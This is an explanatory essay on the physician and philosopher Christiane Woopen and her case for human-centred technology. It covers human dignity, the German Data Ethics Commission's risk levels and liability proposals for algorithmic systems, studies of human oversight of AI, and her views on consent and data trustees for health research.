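# Christiane Woopen's public case for human-centred technology

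## Woopen's public roles and the idea of human dignity

Christiane Woopen is a German physician and philosopher who has advised the German government and the European Commission on the ethics of medicine, data and artificial intelligence. Since October 2021 she has been Hertz Professor at the University of Bonn, where she founded and directs the Center for Life Ethics. In interviews, speeches and press statements she argues for human-centred technology, meaning technology that is designed to serve human rights, freedom and well-being and is judged by whether it does. She bases this argument on human dignity, the unconditional worth of every person, which rules out treating anyone as a mere object.

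### Offices and dates

Woopen studied medicine in Cologne, worked for two years in the obstetrics and gynaecology department of a Cologne hospital, and then studied philosophy in Bonn and Hagen. She became professor of ethics and theory of medicine at the University of Cologne in 2009. According to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. med. Christiane Woopen*, she sat on Germany's National Ethics Council from 2001 to 2008, was vice chair of its successor, the German Ethics Council, from 2008 to 2012, and chaired it from 2012 to 2016. The government and the parliament each choose half of the German Ethics Council's 26 members, and the council advises both.

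In 2017 Woopen became chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), the European Commission's independent advisory body on ethics. Accounts from 2021 differ on when this term ended, and the University of Bonn gives only the year. In *Wer bist du, Mensch?*, the programme for a 2021 panel, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe introduced Woopen as a Cologne professor who had chaired the EGE "until recently", so the term must have ended before Woopen moved to Bonn in October. The date matters for attribution because other people produced the EGE's later publications.

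Her best-known work on digital technology comes from a much shorter appointment. On 18 July 2018 the German government set up the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) and gave it one year to develop ethical guidelines and specific recommendations. The University of Cologne, in *The Data Ethics Commission presents its Opinion to the German Federal Government*, dates the mandate to September 2018. The sixteen members came from technology, ethics, law and various organisations, and included Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection*, 2019). Woopen and Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, led the group as co-spokespersons. The government had asked about algorithm-based decisions, artificial intelligence and data. The members rearranged these questions under two headings, data and algorithmic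 systems (software that makes, prepares or shapes decisions), because they saw AI as only one kind of algorithmic system.

The Commission presented its opinion, with 75 recommendations, in Berlin on 23 October 2019. Its members called for a human-centred and value-oriented "European way" in technology. Woopen told the press that day that the opinion was "like a construction plan for a bridge". In her comparison, the bridge rests on European values and leads to a future that protects each person's basic freedoms and rights, but politics, business and science still have to build it. By January 2024, Wendehorst (2024) was asking in *Datenethikkommission revisited* whether the recommendations needed an update.

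### What dignity means in German law and in Kant

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Lüttich, in *Die Würde des Menschen ist unantastbar*, finds the term's first, rather incidental legal use in the Weimar constitution of 1919, which made a life worthy of human beings an aim of the economic order. Dignity moved to the front of the constitution after the crimes of the Nazi state. German courts and legal scholars usually explain it through the "object formula", which holds that the state violates dignity when it reduces a person to a mere object of its action. Courts may not weigh dignity against other interests, as they do with most basic rights.

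A 2004 ruling shows how the principle of human dignity can limit a surveillance law. Parliament had amended Article 13 of the Basic Law, which protects the home, so that police could bug private homes. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, the justice minister, had resigned when she could not stop the change. She then went to the Federal Constitutional Court with two fellow liberals, Gerhart Baum and Burkhard Hirsch. *Vigilance Is Required* recounts that the judges left the constitutional amendment in place but held that large parts of the surveillance law violated human dignity.

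The philosophical source of this idea of dignity is Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things, which have a price and can be replaced, from persons, who have dignity and are irreplaceable. One must therefore treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. A patient may use a surgeon as a means to health, so long as the patient also treats the surgeon as a person with purposes of her own. Kant based dignity on autonomy, in a passage that Forum Privatheit's *Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz für die menschliche Selbstbestimmung* (2020) quotes in a discussion of AI. By autonomy he meant the capacity to bind oneself by a moral law, which is much more than choosing without interference.

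The Data Ethics Commission (2019) put dignity first among seven principles, ahead of self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. It defined dignity as presupposing the unconditional value of every human being and prohibiting practices such as the total digital monitoring of a person or a person's humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion. The German original is slightly broader in two places. Where the English has "monitoring", the German has *Totalvermessung* (total measurement), which can also describe turning a person's whole life into scores and profiles when nobody is watching in the ordinary sense. The German also ascribes worth to every "human living being", a phrase that doesn't mention reason or any other capacity.

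The members drew the principle underlying the rest of their opinion from the same understanding of the human being. It holds that technology serves people and people do not become subject to technology. They offered no proof of this, but pointed to the constitution and Europe's intellectual history as its basis. The English version calls the principle an "incontrovertible fact", which is an odd description of a moral commitment. The German wording is better because it says the principle holds *unverrückbar*, or immovably. Woopen signed this text with fifteen other people, so it is better evidence of what she could agree to than of how she would argue for it.

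### Woopen at the 2018 conference on dignity

The better source for Woopen's own reasoning is a discussion in Berlin on 28 June 2018, three weeks before the government set up the Data Ethics Commission. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) was marking its tenth anniversary with two days on dignity and new technologies, and it published the proceedings as *Des Menschen Würde in unserer Hand* (2018). Woopen sat on the closing panel as chair of the EGE, beside members of the Austrian, French, Swiss and British ethics bodies. Peter Dabrock, who then chaired the Council, began by admitting that after two days of lectures nobody could state exactly what human dignity is or how it applies. He asked the panel whether their own bodies worked with the concept at all.

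Woopen drew on the EGE's recent statement on artificial intelligence, robotics and "so-called autonomous systems" in her answer. She said the link to dignity was immediate because Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it. She explained that the EGE wrote "so-called" because it disputed that a machine can be autonomous. In its view, the word should keep its moral content and be reserved for the human capacity to judge and decide.

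Dignity was the first of the statement's nine principles. Woopen said the group had described two areas where developers and users of algorithms must take dignity into account, but had not tried to define the term.

There are limits to how far artificial intelligence may rate individuals or groups. Woopen called this an implicit but clear message to China, whose social scoring she described as a deep and comprehensive rating that affects people's life chances, such as which school their children attend and how they may travel.

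The other concerns conversation. Woopen relied on what she called a relational and social understanding of dignity, which concerns how people stand towards each other. Google had just developed a system that could telephone a restaurant to book a table, and the person who picked up could not tell whether the caller was human. Woopen started to say that this contradicts dignity, then said instead that one must at least consider how far it is possible. She did not hesitate in the same way when she reported the EGE's position that people must know whether they are dealing with a human being or a system that pretends to be one.

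She added that dignity would also figure in the EGE's coming opinion on the future of work, for which the group was discussing working conditions, the tie between paid employment and social security, and the value of unpaid work. These topics are very different from the bugging of homes, and as dignity is applied to a wider range of questions, it becomes less obvious that the concept plays the same role in each.

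Dabrock then asked how ethics councils could keep public debate open while trust in experts and in democracy was falling. Woopen drew on Hannah Arendt's *Vita activa*, a book from the late 1950s about the human urge to escape the conditions of human life, whether by altering heredity or by leaving the earth. Arendt had concluded that such choices belong neither to experts nor to professional politicians, because they are political in the full sense and concern everyone. Woopen argued that ethics councils can be model places for that kind of debate. They can show that it is good to have many ideas of the good life, though some views should be fought, and that results in ethics are provisional, as in the natural sciences.

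Woopen thought the biggest task was to make explicit the picture of the human being (*Menschenbild*) behind each proposal. A regulation might assume that people pursue their own interests, that they are social beings who care for the common good, or that they stand in relation to something beyond this world. She wanted people to notice where their own picture was too narrow, not to agree on a single one. Her reason came from the psychologist Barry Schwartz, who in *Why We Work* distinguishes the technology of things from the technology of ideas. People can redesign or scrap a faulty device, but the influence of an idea about human nature is harder to see, because over long periods people build institutions around it, and those institutions then affect how well a society can absorb new inventions. Lawmakers who regulate AI on an unexamined picture of the human being may therefore help to entrench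 it.

This gives Woopen a second concern alongside the two limits. A scoring system can wrong the person it rates, and it can also lead everyone to think of people as things with ratings. She did not explicitly connect this to dignity, and she offered no evidence that regulation has such effects, which would be hard to test.

The question came up again at the 2021 Karlsruhe panel, which ITAS built around a book of essays also called *Wer bist du, Mensch?* ("Who are you, human?"). The essays are about how science and technology change people's understanding of themselves. Woopen had ten minutes for questions about the book, then joined the theologian Thomas Söding, the philosopher Janina Loh and the media computer scientist Karsten Wendland in a discussion titled "The human being in the mirror of technology". The programme doesn't record what anyone said, so it shows only that the theme still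 occupied her.

Woopen is not known to have explained her view of dignity and AI in any interview from 2023 to 2026. The closest source is a slide by Woopen (2023), from a talk on the medicine of the future, with a recommendation for states to set criteria for sharing scarce goods in a pandemic with due regard to the moral equality of all people. Moral equality is close to dignity, but the recommendation concerns the distribution of medical supplies rather than AI.

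### Is dignity too vague, or redundant?

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the standard objection to the concept of dignity in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Dignity Is a Useless Concept*. Macklin argued that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise notions, above all respect for persons and their autonomy, or mere slogans, and that medical ethics could drop the word without losing anything.

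Woopen heard versions of both charges on the Berlin panel. Christiane Druml, who chaired the Austrian bioethics commission, called dignity a very vague concept that opposing parties always claim for their own side. Frédéric Worms, of the French national ethics committee, gave the example of two French associations, one of which invokes dignity to campaign for assisted suicide and the other to oppose any ending of life. David Archard, chair of Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, said that English-speaking philosophers tend to regard dignity as either a stand-in for something else or meaningless, and prefer to speak of autonomy, freedom, justice, harm and benefit. When Woopen spoke again after all three, she discussed Arendt and the *Menschenbild* and did not answer the other speakers.

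Woopen's procedure partly answers the charge that dignity is vague. The EGE named practices instead of defining the concept, and the Data Ethics Commission did much the same a year later. A concept can guide decisions through clear cases even if nobody can define it, as German courts have found. This also fits the Commission's experience. According to an account published by FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, the Commission's members quickly agreed on general statements, disagreed as soon as they looked at details, and made progress by working through concrete scenarios.

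But the clear cases lie at the extremes. Car insurance that sets premiums by recording how a customer drives falls between them, because it rates persons but is not total measurement. The Data Ethics Commission recommended strict conditions for it. Insurers must keep out of the intimate areas of private life, the data must have a clear causal relationship to the risk, and the price difference between personalised and ordinary tariffs should stay below a percentage that the members left open. Nobody could derive that percentage from the concept of dignity, so Druml and Macklin are right about the large middle ground between the extremes.

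A better reply to the charge that dignity is redundant, though not Woopen's own, is that dignity also protects people who cannot exercise autonomy in Macklin's sense. An infant or a person with advanced dementia makes few or no choices that others could respect, yet it would be wrong to use either as a mere object. The Commission's phrase about every human living being covers them, but a principle of respect for choices does not, at least not directly. Dignity may also matter where people have given consent. *Some Reflections on Dignity as an Alternative Legal Concept in Data Protection* observes that many people lose sight of what happens to intimate data once they have agreed to hand it over. It argues that breaches of privacy and data protection rules cannot fully account for the resulting unease, and that dignity could act as a constraint on such practices. If that is right, some uses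 of a person remain wrong even when the person has clicked "accept". Respect for autonomy has trouble explaining why, unless it means autonomy in Kant's demanding sense, which is very nearly the same idea as dignity.

Woopen's scoring example supports this reply better than her telephone example does. When a child misses a school place because of a parent's score, no one has overridden a choice the child made. The restaurant employee who talks to a machine without knowing it is deceived, which is already wrong on ordinary grounds of respect for autonomy.

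A critic can still use Archard's longer list to argue that justice explains what is wrong with the school place. Dignity would then add only its rank as an ultimate value. Worms argued similarly on the panel that if saving life counts as an ultimate value, people who want to set a limit to it need another ultimate value, such as dignity. Andrea Büchler, who presided over the Swiss commission for human medicine, also said that people turn to dignity when they look for red lines that no benefit may override. But they rarely agree on where those lines run, she said, so her commission uses the concept sparingly. For Woopen's argument, this means that dignity can rule out a society of total measurement, but most decisions about algorithmic systems, including the insurance tariff, need further principles.

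## Human responsibility for decisions made by machines

The bodies that Woopen led held that a human being must always answer for the decision when software refuses a loan or overlooks a tumour. This principle is separate from that of dignity, which seldom settles who must put things right in such cases.

Woopen's clearest known remark on this came at the 2018 Berlin panel, where she said that machines are only "so-called autonomous" because judging and deciding belong to people. She did not say who answers for a machine's mistake. The EGE had addressed that question in March of that year, when Woopen was its chair. Its members wrote that moral responsibility cannot pass to technology, and that humans rather than computers should stay in control and so remain responsible. They took this idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. Woopen is not known to have applied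 it to chatbots or medical AI in any interview or talk from 2023 to 2026, so the detailed argument has to come from texts she wrote or signed with others.

The most detailed of these is the opinion of the Datenethikkommission. Its members started from the view that people are morally responsible for their goals, their reasons and the means they choose, including algorithms. Hansen (2021), in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, recalled that the members reworded the text until everyone could accept it, and that nobody entered a dissenting vote. Woopen therefore accepted the rules, whoever drafted them.

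### Five levels of criticality

The Commission wanted stricter rules for systems that can do more harm. It called this potential for harm "criticality" and defined it as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly each person could suffer, how many people the system affects, and how much it harms society. Likelihood depends partly on how large a role the software plays in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the result.

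Hansen, who is the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein and sat on the Commission, illustrated the levels with the examples in the last column.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the Commission proposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond ordinary product quality rules | Drinks machine, spam filter |
| 2 | Some | Labelling and a published risk assessment; possibly disclosure to supervisors and later checks | Prices that change with supply and demand |
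| 3 | Regular or significant | Also, where justified, approval before use | Prices tailored to the customer |
| 4 | Serious | Also stricter oversight, up to publishing the factors, their weights and the data used, and a live interface for supervisors | Tailored prices backed by market power |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

The pricing examples show that a program's level depends on how and where it is used. Much the same program moves to a higher level when a shop starts to tailor prices to individuals, and again when customers cannot buy elsewhere. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, likewise treats criticality as a measure of a system's dangers in a specific context of use. The Commission also thought that use by the state generally needs special care and, at a minimum, a comprehensive risk assessment.

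Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to the scheme in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020). It argued that nobody could reliably tell "significant" from "serious" harm, and asked whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine would now need supervision. It also complained, wrongly, that the Commission had ignored likelihood, which is half of the definition. Its best point was that a regulator who asks how much harm an algorithm might do should also ask how often people get the same decision wrong without it. The Commission's criteria do not mention this comparison.

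Independent experts were friendlier but had doubts about how the scheme would work. In Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), an information systems researcher in Münster asked who would set the levels and whether that process would have democratic legitimacy. A media scholar in Paderborn doubted that five simple levels could capture so much complexity. The Commission had left this to lawmakers, who were to write a test with fixed criteria. Until they did, assigning a level to a system in the middle of the pyramid, or choosing between a complete and a partial ban at the top, was largely a matter of judgement.

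### Why a machine should not be liable

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that the robots themselves could owe compensation. The Data Ethics Commission advised against pursuing the idea. Its members wrote that the idea is ethically indefensible if its supporters rely on a likeness between humans and machines, and that it solves no problem if they only want a new legal form, like a type of company.

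The members gave no further reasons in their summary, but they may have had two in mind. A robot has no money unless somebody gives it some, so the law would still have to decide who must fund or insure it, and could just as well make that person liable directly. A poorly funded electronic person would also help its owner, because victims could claim only what the machine owned.

The Commission preferred to treat the machine like an assistant. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, anyone who uses other people to carry out an obligation is liable for their fault as if it were his own. The members wanted a similar rule for autonomous systems. If a bank uses such a system to check whether customers are creditworthy, for example, they said it should be at least as liable to the customer as if an employee had done the check.

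They did not assign this system a level, but by their criteria it probably belongs at level 3, since a family can lose a home over a wrong refusal, a hidden bias can hurt a whole group, and a large bank repeats the same error many times. A lender with great market power might reach level 4. At level 3 the bank would have to tell applicants that it uses an algorithm and give them meaningful information about the logic. It would also have to publish a risk assessment that covers error rates, including those for particular groups, and it might need approval before using the system. In some cases it would have to give an applicant an individual explanation. If the system confused two customers and refused one of them, the bank could not defend itself by blaming the software or its supplier.

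One weakness of the comparison with an employee is that Section 278 depends on fault, and software cannot be careless. A court could ask whether an employee who made the same mistake would have been careless, but this test is harder to apply when the machine works in a way no employee does, or normally performs much better than one.

The law does not yet fully reflect this proposal. Wendehorst, Woopen's former co-spokesperson, listed the attribution of AI among the unsolved problems in January 2024, although lawmakers had addressed most of the other recommendations in some form. The EU has since adopted a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would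 withdraw a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI. The bank's customer still has to rely on national law.

### Overriding automatic enforcement

The Data Ethics Commission also worried about machines that enforce rules. For instance, a car could refuse to exceed the speed limit even when the driver is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. The members denied that people have a general right to break rules, but thought that complete automatic enforcement raises several ethical concerns. They wrote that designers should generally let a human suspend technical enforcement in individual cases, and that enforcement must stay proportionate to the possible offence.

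The members' summary doesn't list the concerns, but the car example suggests one. Lawmakers write rules for typical situations and rely on people to recognise the exceptions. If a car cannot exceed the speed limit, its driver can't choose to speed to the hospital and explain that choice to a court afterwards. An override therefore keeps a person responsible for the decision, though it also lets some people abuse it. A media law professor in Stuttgart, whose comments the Science Media Center also published, complained that the Commission had simply asserted that there is no general right to disobey. The complaint is fair, because how easy an override should be depends on how much weight one gives that claim.

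This recommendation allows for some algorithmic decisions without human control. The Commission wanted more fully automated procedures in public administration, especially where the state grants benefits, provided that citizens had enough protection. It was much stricter about courts and lawmaking, where it wanted algorithms to do only marginal tasks.

### Responsibility at the design stage

Liability applies after damage has occurred, but Woopen's later work addresses the earlier stage of design. Mehlich and Woopen (2025), in *From applied ethics to innovation practice*, argue that innovators often identify the ethical, legal and social implications of a new technology too late, which creates risks for regulators, those who apply the technology, users and society. They propose an "ethics-by-design" approach that brings these implications into design decisions, so that ethics is used to help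 shape a product and not only to judge it.

Technology policy has long faced the difficulty that developers can change a product most easily before they know what it will do. By the time they know, customers and suppliers already depend on it. In the bank's case, the early decisions would include which data the system may use, whether a wrongly refused loan counts as a worse error than a bad debt, and how much of the reasoning a loan officer gets to see. Someone makes each of these choices even if nobody thinks of them as ethical. An ethics-by-design process can record who made each choice and why, which makes it easier to hold somebody responsible later. Any such process also depends on the people in it having the authority to delay a product, which a method alone cannot give them.

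### The German Ethics Council in 2023

The Deutscher Ethikrat published its own opinion on humans and machines in March 2023, seven years after Woopen had left, so the opinion is not evidence of her views. It is also not fully independent of the Data Ethics Commission, because the philosopher Judith Simon belonged to both bodies.

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) agreed that machines cannot bear responsibility because they do not act for reasons of their own. But it applied a different test, asking whether a use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's ability to act for their own reasons and to be the source of what they do. It applied this test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and concluded in a short summary that the challenges lie in the details of the technology, its context and the institutions around it.

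The pyramid and the Council's test can give different results. A program that drafts every letter in a government office may do no measurable harm and so rank low on the pyramid. The Council would still ask whether the officials can write and justify a decision without it. This question is an important addition to the principle of responsibility, because people who no longer understand their own work cannot easily answer for it.

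### Is anyone really responsible for a learning system?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument against the principle in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. A learning system changes its behaviour through experience after it leaves the factory, so in some cases neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted or prevented what it did, and blaming either would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility cannot fill.

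Liability law offers a partial answer. In Germany, the keeper of a car must pay for many accidents even if the keeper did nothing wrong, on the principle that someone who benefits from a dangerous thing should also bear its costs. The Data Ethics Commission thought it very likely that lawmakers would have to adjust fault-based liability at certain points, add new no-fault rules, or both. In *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics* (2025), Brandt, Fritz and colleagues suggest that product liability could place more responsibility on the developers of AI. Such rules get victims compensated, but a duty to pay is different from blame, which was Matthias's subject.

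The reply on blame is that a hospital installing a system that keeps learning knows it may behave in unforeseen ways, so the hospital is responsible for taking that risk, for testing the system and for switching it off when something looks wrong. This argument works well when the hospital was careless, but less well when everybody took reasonable care and a patient died anyway. In that case there may be nobody to blame, as with some deaths in ordinary surgery, and the principle that a human must answer can only mean that somebody has to explain what happened, compensate the family and change the system.

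### Do human overseers just follow the machine?

The other, more practical objection is that if the human who checks a machine's output nearly always accepts it, the check protects nobody and mainly provides someone to blame. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities (BBAW, 2020) describes a related "automation paradox". People automate work because they think machines are better at it, yet they must step in when the machine fails, and by then they may have lost the skill.

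Two studies from 2025 support these worries. In one, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the loss came only from the three cases with bad advice, they scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial was small, and a hospital would not buy a system that is wrong half the time, but training clearly did not stop bad advice from misleading the doctors.

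Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors' skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. A decline in skill within three months would also be surprisingly fast for doctors as experienced as these.

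The Data Ethics Commission had anticipated part of the problem. It distinguished decisions that people merely base on calculated information from "algorithm-driven" decisions, in which the output limits a person's real choices. It warned that such systems can influence decisions almost as strongly as full automation does, and wanted legal protection to cover them too. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though a bank employee formally makes the final choice.

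Bitkom had proposed that people should be able to demand a manual review of automated decisions that disadvantage them. This would focus human attention on disputed cases and should reduce routine approval, but it misses errors that the person affected never notices, such as an overlooked polyp. For such errors, the hospital has to test the doctors who oversee the AI, for example by planting known errors and having them do some examinations without AI. If the doctors fail, responsibility should move up to the managers who relied on them, because a doctor with two minutes per scan and no practice reading scans without AI has little control over the result.

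## Personal control over data in health research

Software that finds polyps or reads scans depends on the records of earlier patients. Woopen's fullest known statement on who may use such records, and on what terms, is the interview *Data-driven research needs ethics and a systematic approach*, which Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned printer of German identity cards, published in August 2021. In it she gave her own views rather than a commission's agreed position.

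### A health system that learns from its patients

Woopen wants what she calls a learning healthcare system. Doctors and hospitals collect and organise data from everyday care, researchers evaluate them, and doctors and hospitals apply the findings in treating patients, which produces new data. Clinical trials usually follow selected patients for a limited time, but everyday records could show which therapy suits which group and where side effects occur. Woopen also expected quicker diagnoses and fewer duplicate examinations. She thought prevention would improve too, because the data could include housing and working conditions, whose importance for health the pandemic had made obvious.

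In *Digitale Transformation und ethische Verantwortung*, slides for a talk, Woopen (2019) listed among the aims for future healthcare that patients control their own health data and that researchers continuously evaluate data from care. These aims can conflict, because every patient who withholds data makes the evaluation less complete.

One slide suggests how she hoped to reconcile them. It repeats the German Ethics Council's 2017 definition of data sovereignty, which Woopen adopted although she had left the Council before it published the definition. Alena Buyx, a later chair of the Council, summarised it in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Patientenorientierte Datennutzung* (2023) as shaping one's informational freedom in a way that fits the risks and opportunities. On this view, people exercise control when they share data on their own terms as much as when they keep data secret.

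### Solidarity, and the rare case of a duty

Surveys during the pandemic found many people willing to give researchers their data. Woopen was cautious about these surveys because even the wording of a question can change the answer. She believed many people would share their data for a good purpose, but nobody would if doing so could raise their insurance costs or hurt their chances of getting a job.

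The interviewer asked whether people have a moral duty to share their data once they no longer have to fear such disadvantages. Woopen called sharing an act of solidarity and said a duty went too far. She made one exception, for cases where releasing a person's data is absolutely necessary to reach a very important goal, but gave no example.

Rare diseases show how narrow this exception is. A podcast by ZEVEDI, a German centre for research on responsible digitalisation, explains that such diseases often have no clinical studies because so few people have them. Researchers must rely on data from everyday treatment, which patients never agreed to release for research, and they also need the records of many people who may not have the disease. The record of a patient with the disease might be indispensable, but the research can do without any single comparison record, although it fails if everyone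 withholds theirs. By Woopen's test, people in the comparison group therefore have no duty to share, so the research depends on their goodwill.

She therefore emphasised persuasion. She said that people share their data when the purpose is good and when they stand to gain themselves, so researchers should tell them about real successes and who protects the data.

### What is wrong with "data donation"

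German politicians and researchers often speak of "data donation" (*Datenspende*). Woopen found the term misleading and sometimes manipulative. Unlike someone who donates money or a kidney, someone who shares data keeps them, can share them again, and can demand their correction or deletion. She preferred the terms "data disclosure" or "data sharing".

Woopen is right about keeping the data, but her point about taking them back is weaker. In this respect, sharing data is more like a donation than she allowed, because once a study has used a record, researchers cannot unlearn the result and may find it hard to redo the study without that record.

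She also rejected the analogy with organ donation, arguing that it weakens the case for giving researchers more data. German law requires consent for organ donation and lets people exclude particular organs. Data protection law is less strict, because it lets researchers use some data without consent where a statute permits it.

### Consent by preference

Researchers traditionally ask for consent to each study. Woopen suggested "meta-consent", in which people decide in advance how they want to be asked. They can give broad consent for some fields and require a specific request in others. She said some projects indicated that people would accept this model if they had some counselling and guidance.

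A data trustee would keep track of these choices. Woopen described it as an independent institution that represents the interests of the person whose data it looks after. She did not want it to be a platform, a mere database or an intermediary between patients and researchers. Unlike an intermediary, which benefits when the two sides reach a deal, a trustee would owe its loyalty to the patient.

Woopen thought people need such help because individuals bear much of the responsibility for their data but nobody can exercise it fully. She made this point in *Digitalization and health*, an older Deutsche Telekom interview from her Cologne years, where she also called for a health system that gives each person full control. The trustee makes this demand more realistic, because patients can set the terms and leave most of the work to someone else.

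Suppose that Anna, who has diabetes and was once treated for depression, registers with a trustee. With a counsellor's help she gives broad consent to university research on diabetes, and asks to hear about any study that involves a company or her mental health. The model would then work as follows:

1. A university hospital wants to compare how well two common drugs protect the kidneys of people with diabetes. The trustee releases Anna's prescriptions and laboratory values without contacting her.
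2. A company wants to find out whether a diabetes drug affects depression. The trustee tells Anna who is asking and why, and she refuses.
3. An insurer wants the same records to calculate premiums. The trustee turns it down without asking Anna, provided that lawmakers have banned this use, as Woopen wanted.
4. The university finds that one drug works better for patients like Anna, and her doctor changes the prescription.

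The company's study belongs to two fields, and a trustee would often face such overlaps. Woopen did not say who would settle them or who would pay the trustee. A trustee that earned a fee for every release would soon behave like the broker she did not want. The model also can't help research until people register, and many never will.

### Bans on misuse

The danger Woopen mentioned most often is an insurer's request for data. In the Telekom interview, she described insurers that award bonus points for the steps a customer's wristband counts. She said this affects solidarity, and asked why an insurer should reward steps but not meditation. Insurers can thus weaken solidarity with the same data that researchers can use to support it.

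In 2021 Woopen pointed to Germany's Genetic Diagnostics Act, which restricts the use of genetic data, and said that lawmakers could add similar bans for other data that could be used to discriminate. The National Ethics Council had already suggested such bans for insurance and employment, and the Data Ethics Commission had proposed a change to the General Act on Equal Treatment. She also mentioned a ban on unlawfully re-identifying people in anonymised data, and insisted that the state must consistently punish violations. Consent alone would not be enough, since a job applicant who agrees to hand over medical records may have little real choice.

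### Why Woopen treated organs and data differently

Under an opt-out, silence counts as agreement. Woopen was "all in favor" of an informed opt-out for organ donation. The Bundestag had rejected this position in January 2020, and it was still under debate when the German Ethics Council organised a discussion for parliament (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Zur Widerspruchslösung bei der Organspende*, 2026).

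She opposed a general opt-out for health data. She saw a much greater potential for abuse and thought Germany first had to adapt its technology, institutions and laws. She also argued that research is too diverse for one rule, so an opt-out should at most cover defined areas.

It makes sense to treat organs and health data differently, even though organs may seem more personal. Surgeons take organs from a dead donor for one obvious purpose, whereas many people can use a living patient's data for years, for purposes nobody has yet thought of, and misuse may harm the patient. Better safeguards would reduce the potential for abuse and so could remove part of Woopen's case against an opt-out, but her point about the diversity of research would remain.

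### The researchers' case for an opt-out

Wiertz and Boldt report in *Ethical, Legal and Practical Concerns of Implementing New Forms of Consent* that many researchers find consent for each study too cumbersome. Preference-based consent would reduce this burden, but it would not ensure that participants represent the population. If people who are very ill, very busy or uneasy with forms register less often, the remaining records give a distorted picture. Germany's federal health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) accordingly named "comprehensive and representative" data for research as an aim of its 2023 bill.

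Sylvia Thun, a medical informatics specialist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, added a moral argument. In slides published by the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), she called for an opt-out and wrote that her data belong to her and to the "medical community of solidarity". Woopen also appealed to solidarity, but concluded that people should offer their data. Thun's slides imply that a community that pays for everyone's care may assume people have offered their data unless they object. Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says* reports that some industry and health groups went further and warned that even an opt-out would cause "scientific damage".

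The magazine BIOSKOP criticised the idea, calling it a peculiar logic that people who stay silent are supposed to have agreed. The objection is strongest where people do not know that they have a choice. Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, says in heise online's *Constanze Kurz from the CCC* that most people do not know that others receive their health data. Even official information can confuse them. In a leaflet on the new European rules, SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health agency, told citizens that researchers may use their data "with their consent", although the rules do not require consent.

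The case for an opt-out is good where a study needs data from nearly everyone and poses little risk to each person. It is much weaker for data about HIV or mental illness, because a leak can do lasting harm and patients might reasonably expect to be asked for consent.

### The European Health Data Space

In 2021 Woopen welcomed the plan for a European Health Data Space and said she was certain that a European solution was needed. The EU adopted the plan in February 2025 as *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), whose main rules on research apply from March 2029. Woopen is not known to have commented on the final regulation or on Germany's later laws, so one can compare them only with her 2021 remarks.

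A researcher who wants data must apply to a public health data access body. It checks whether the purpose is on the permitted list, whether the data are necessary, and whether anonymised data would do. It normally has three months to decide. Successful applicants work with the data in a secure computing environment, from which they may download only results that are not personal data. The regulation forbids them to re-identify anyone or to use the data for decisions on job offers or insurance premiums. As written, these rules meet much of Woopen's demand for a safe framework, but it is not yet known how strictly the authorities will enforce them.

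The regulation departs from Woopen's model on consent. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) explains that research use is the default and that individuals have a right to opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and to reverse that decision. If Anna does not opt out, both the university and the company can apply for her data, and no trustee tells her about the request. The access body protects her through its general checks, but it does not represent her.

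Opting out has limits too. It doesn't affect permits that an access body has already issued, which can last ten years and be extended once by up to ten more. Member states may also let public health bodies, or others acting for them, use the data of people who have opted out if they cannot get the data in time by other means. This resembles the exceptional duty that Woopen accepted in 2021 but is broader, because the permitted purposes include scientific research "for important reasons of public interest".

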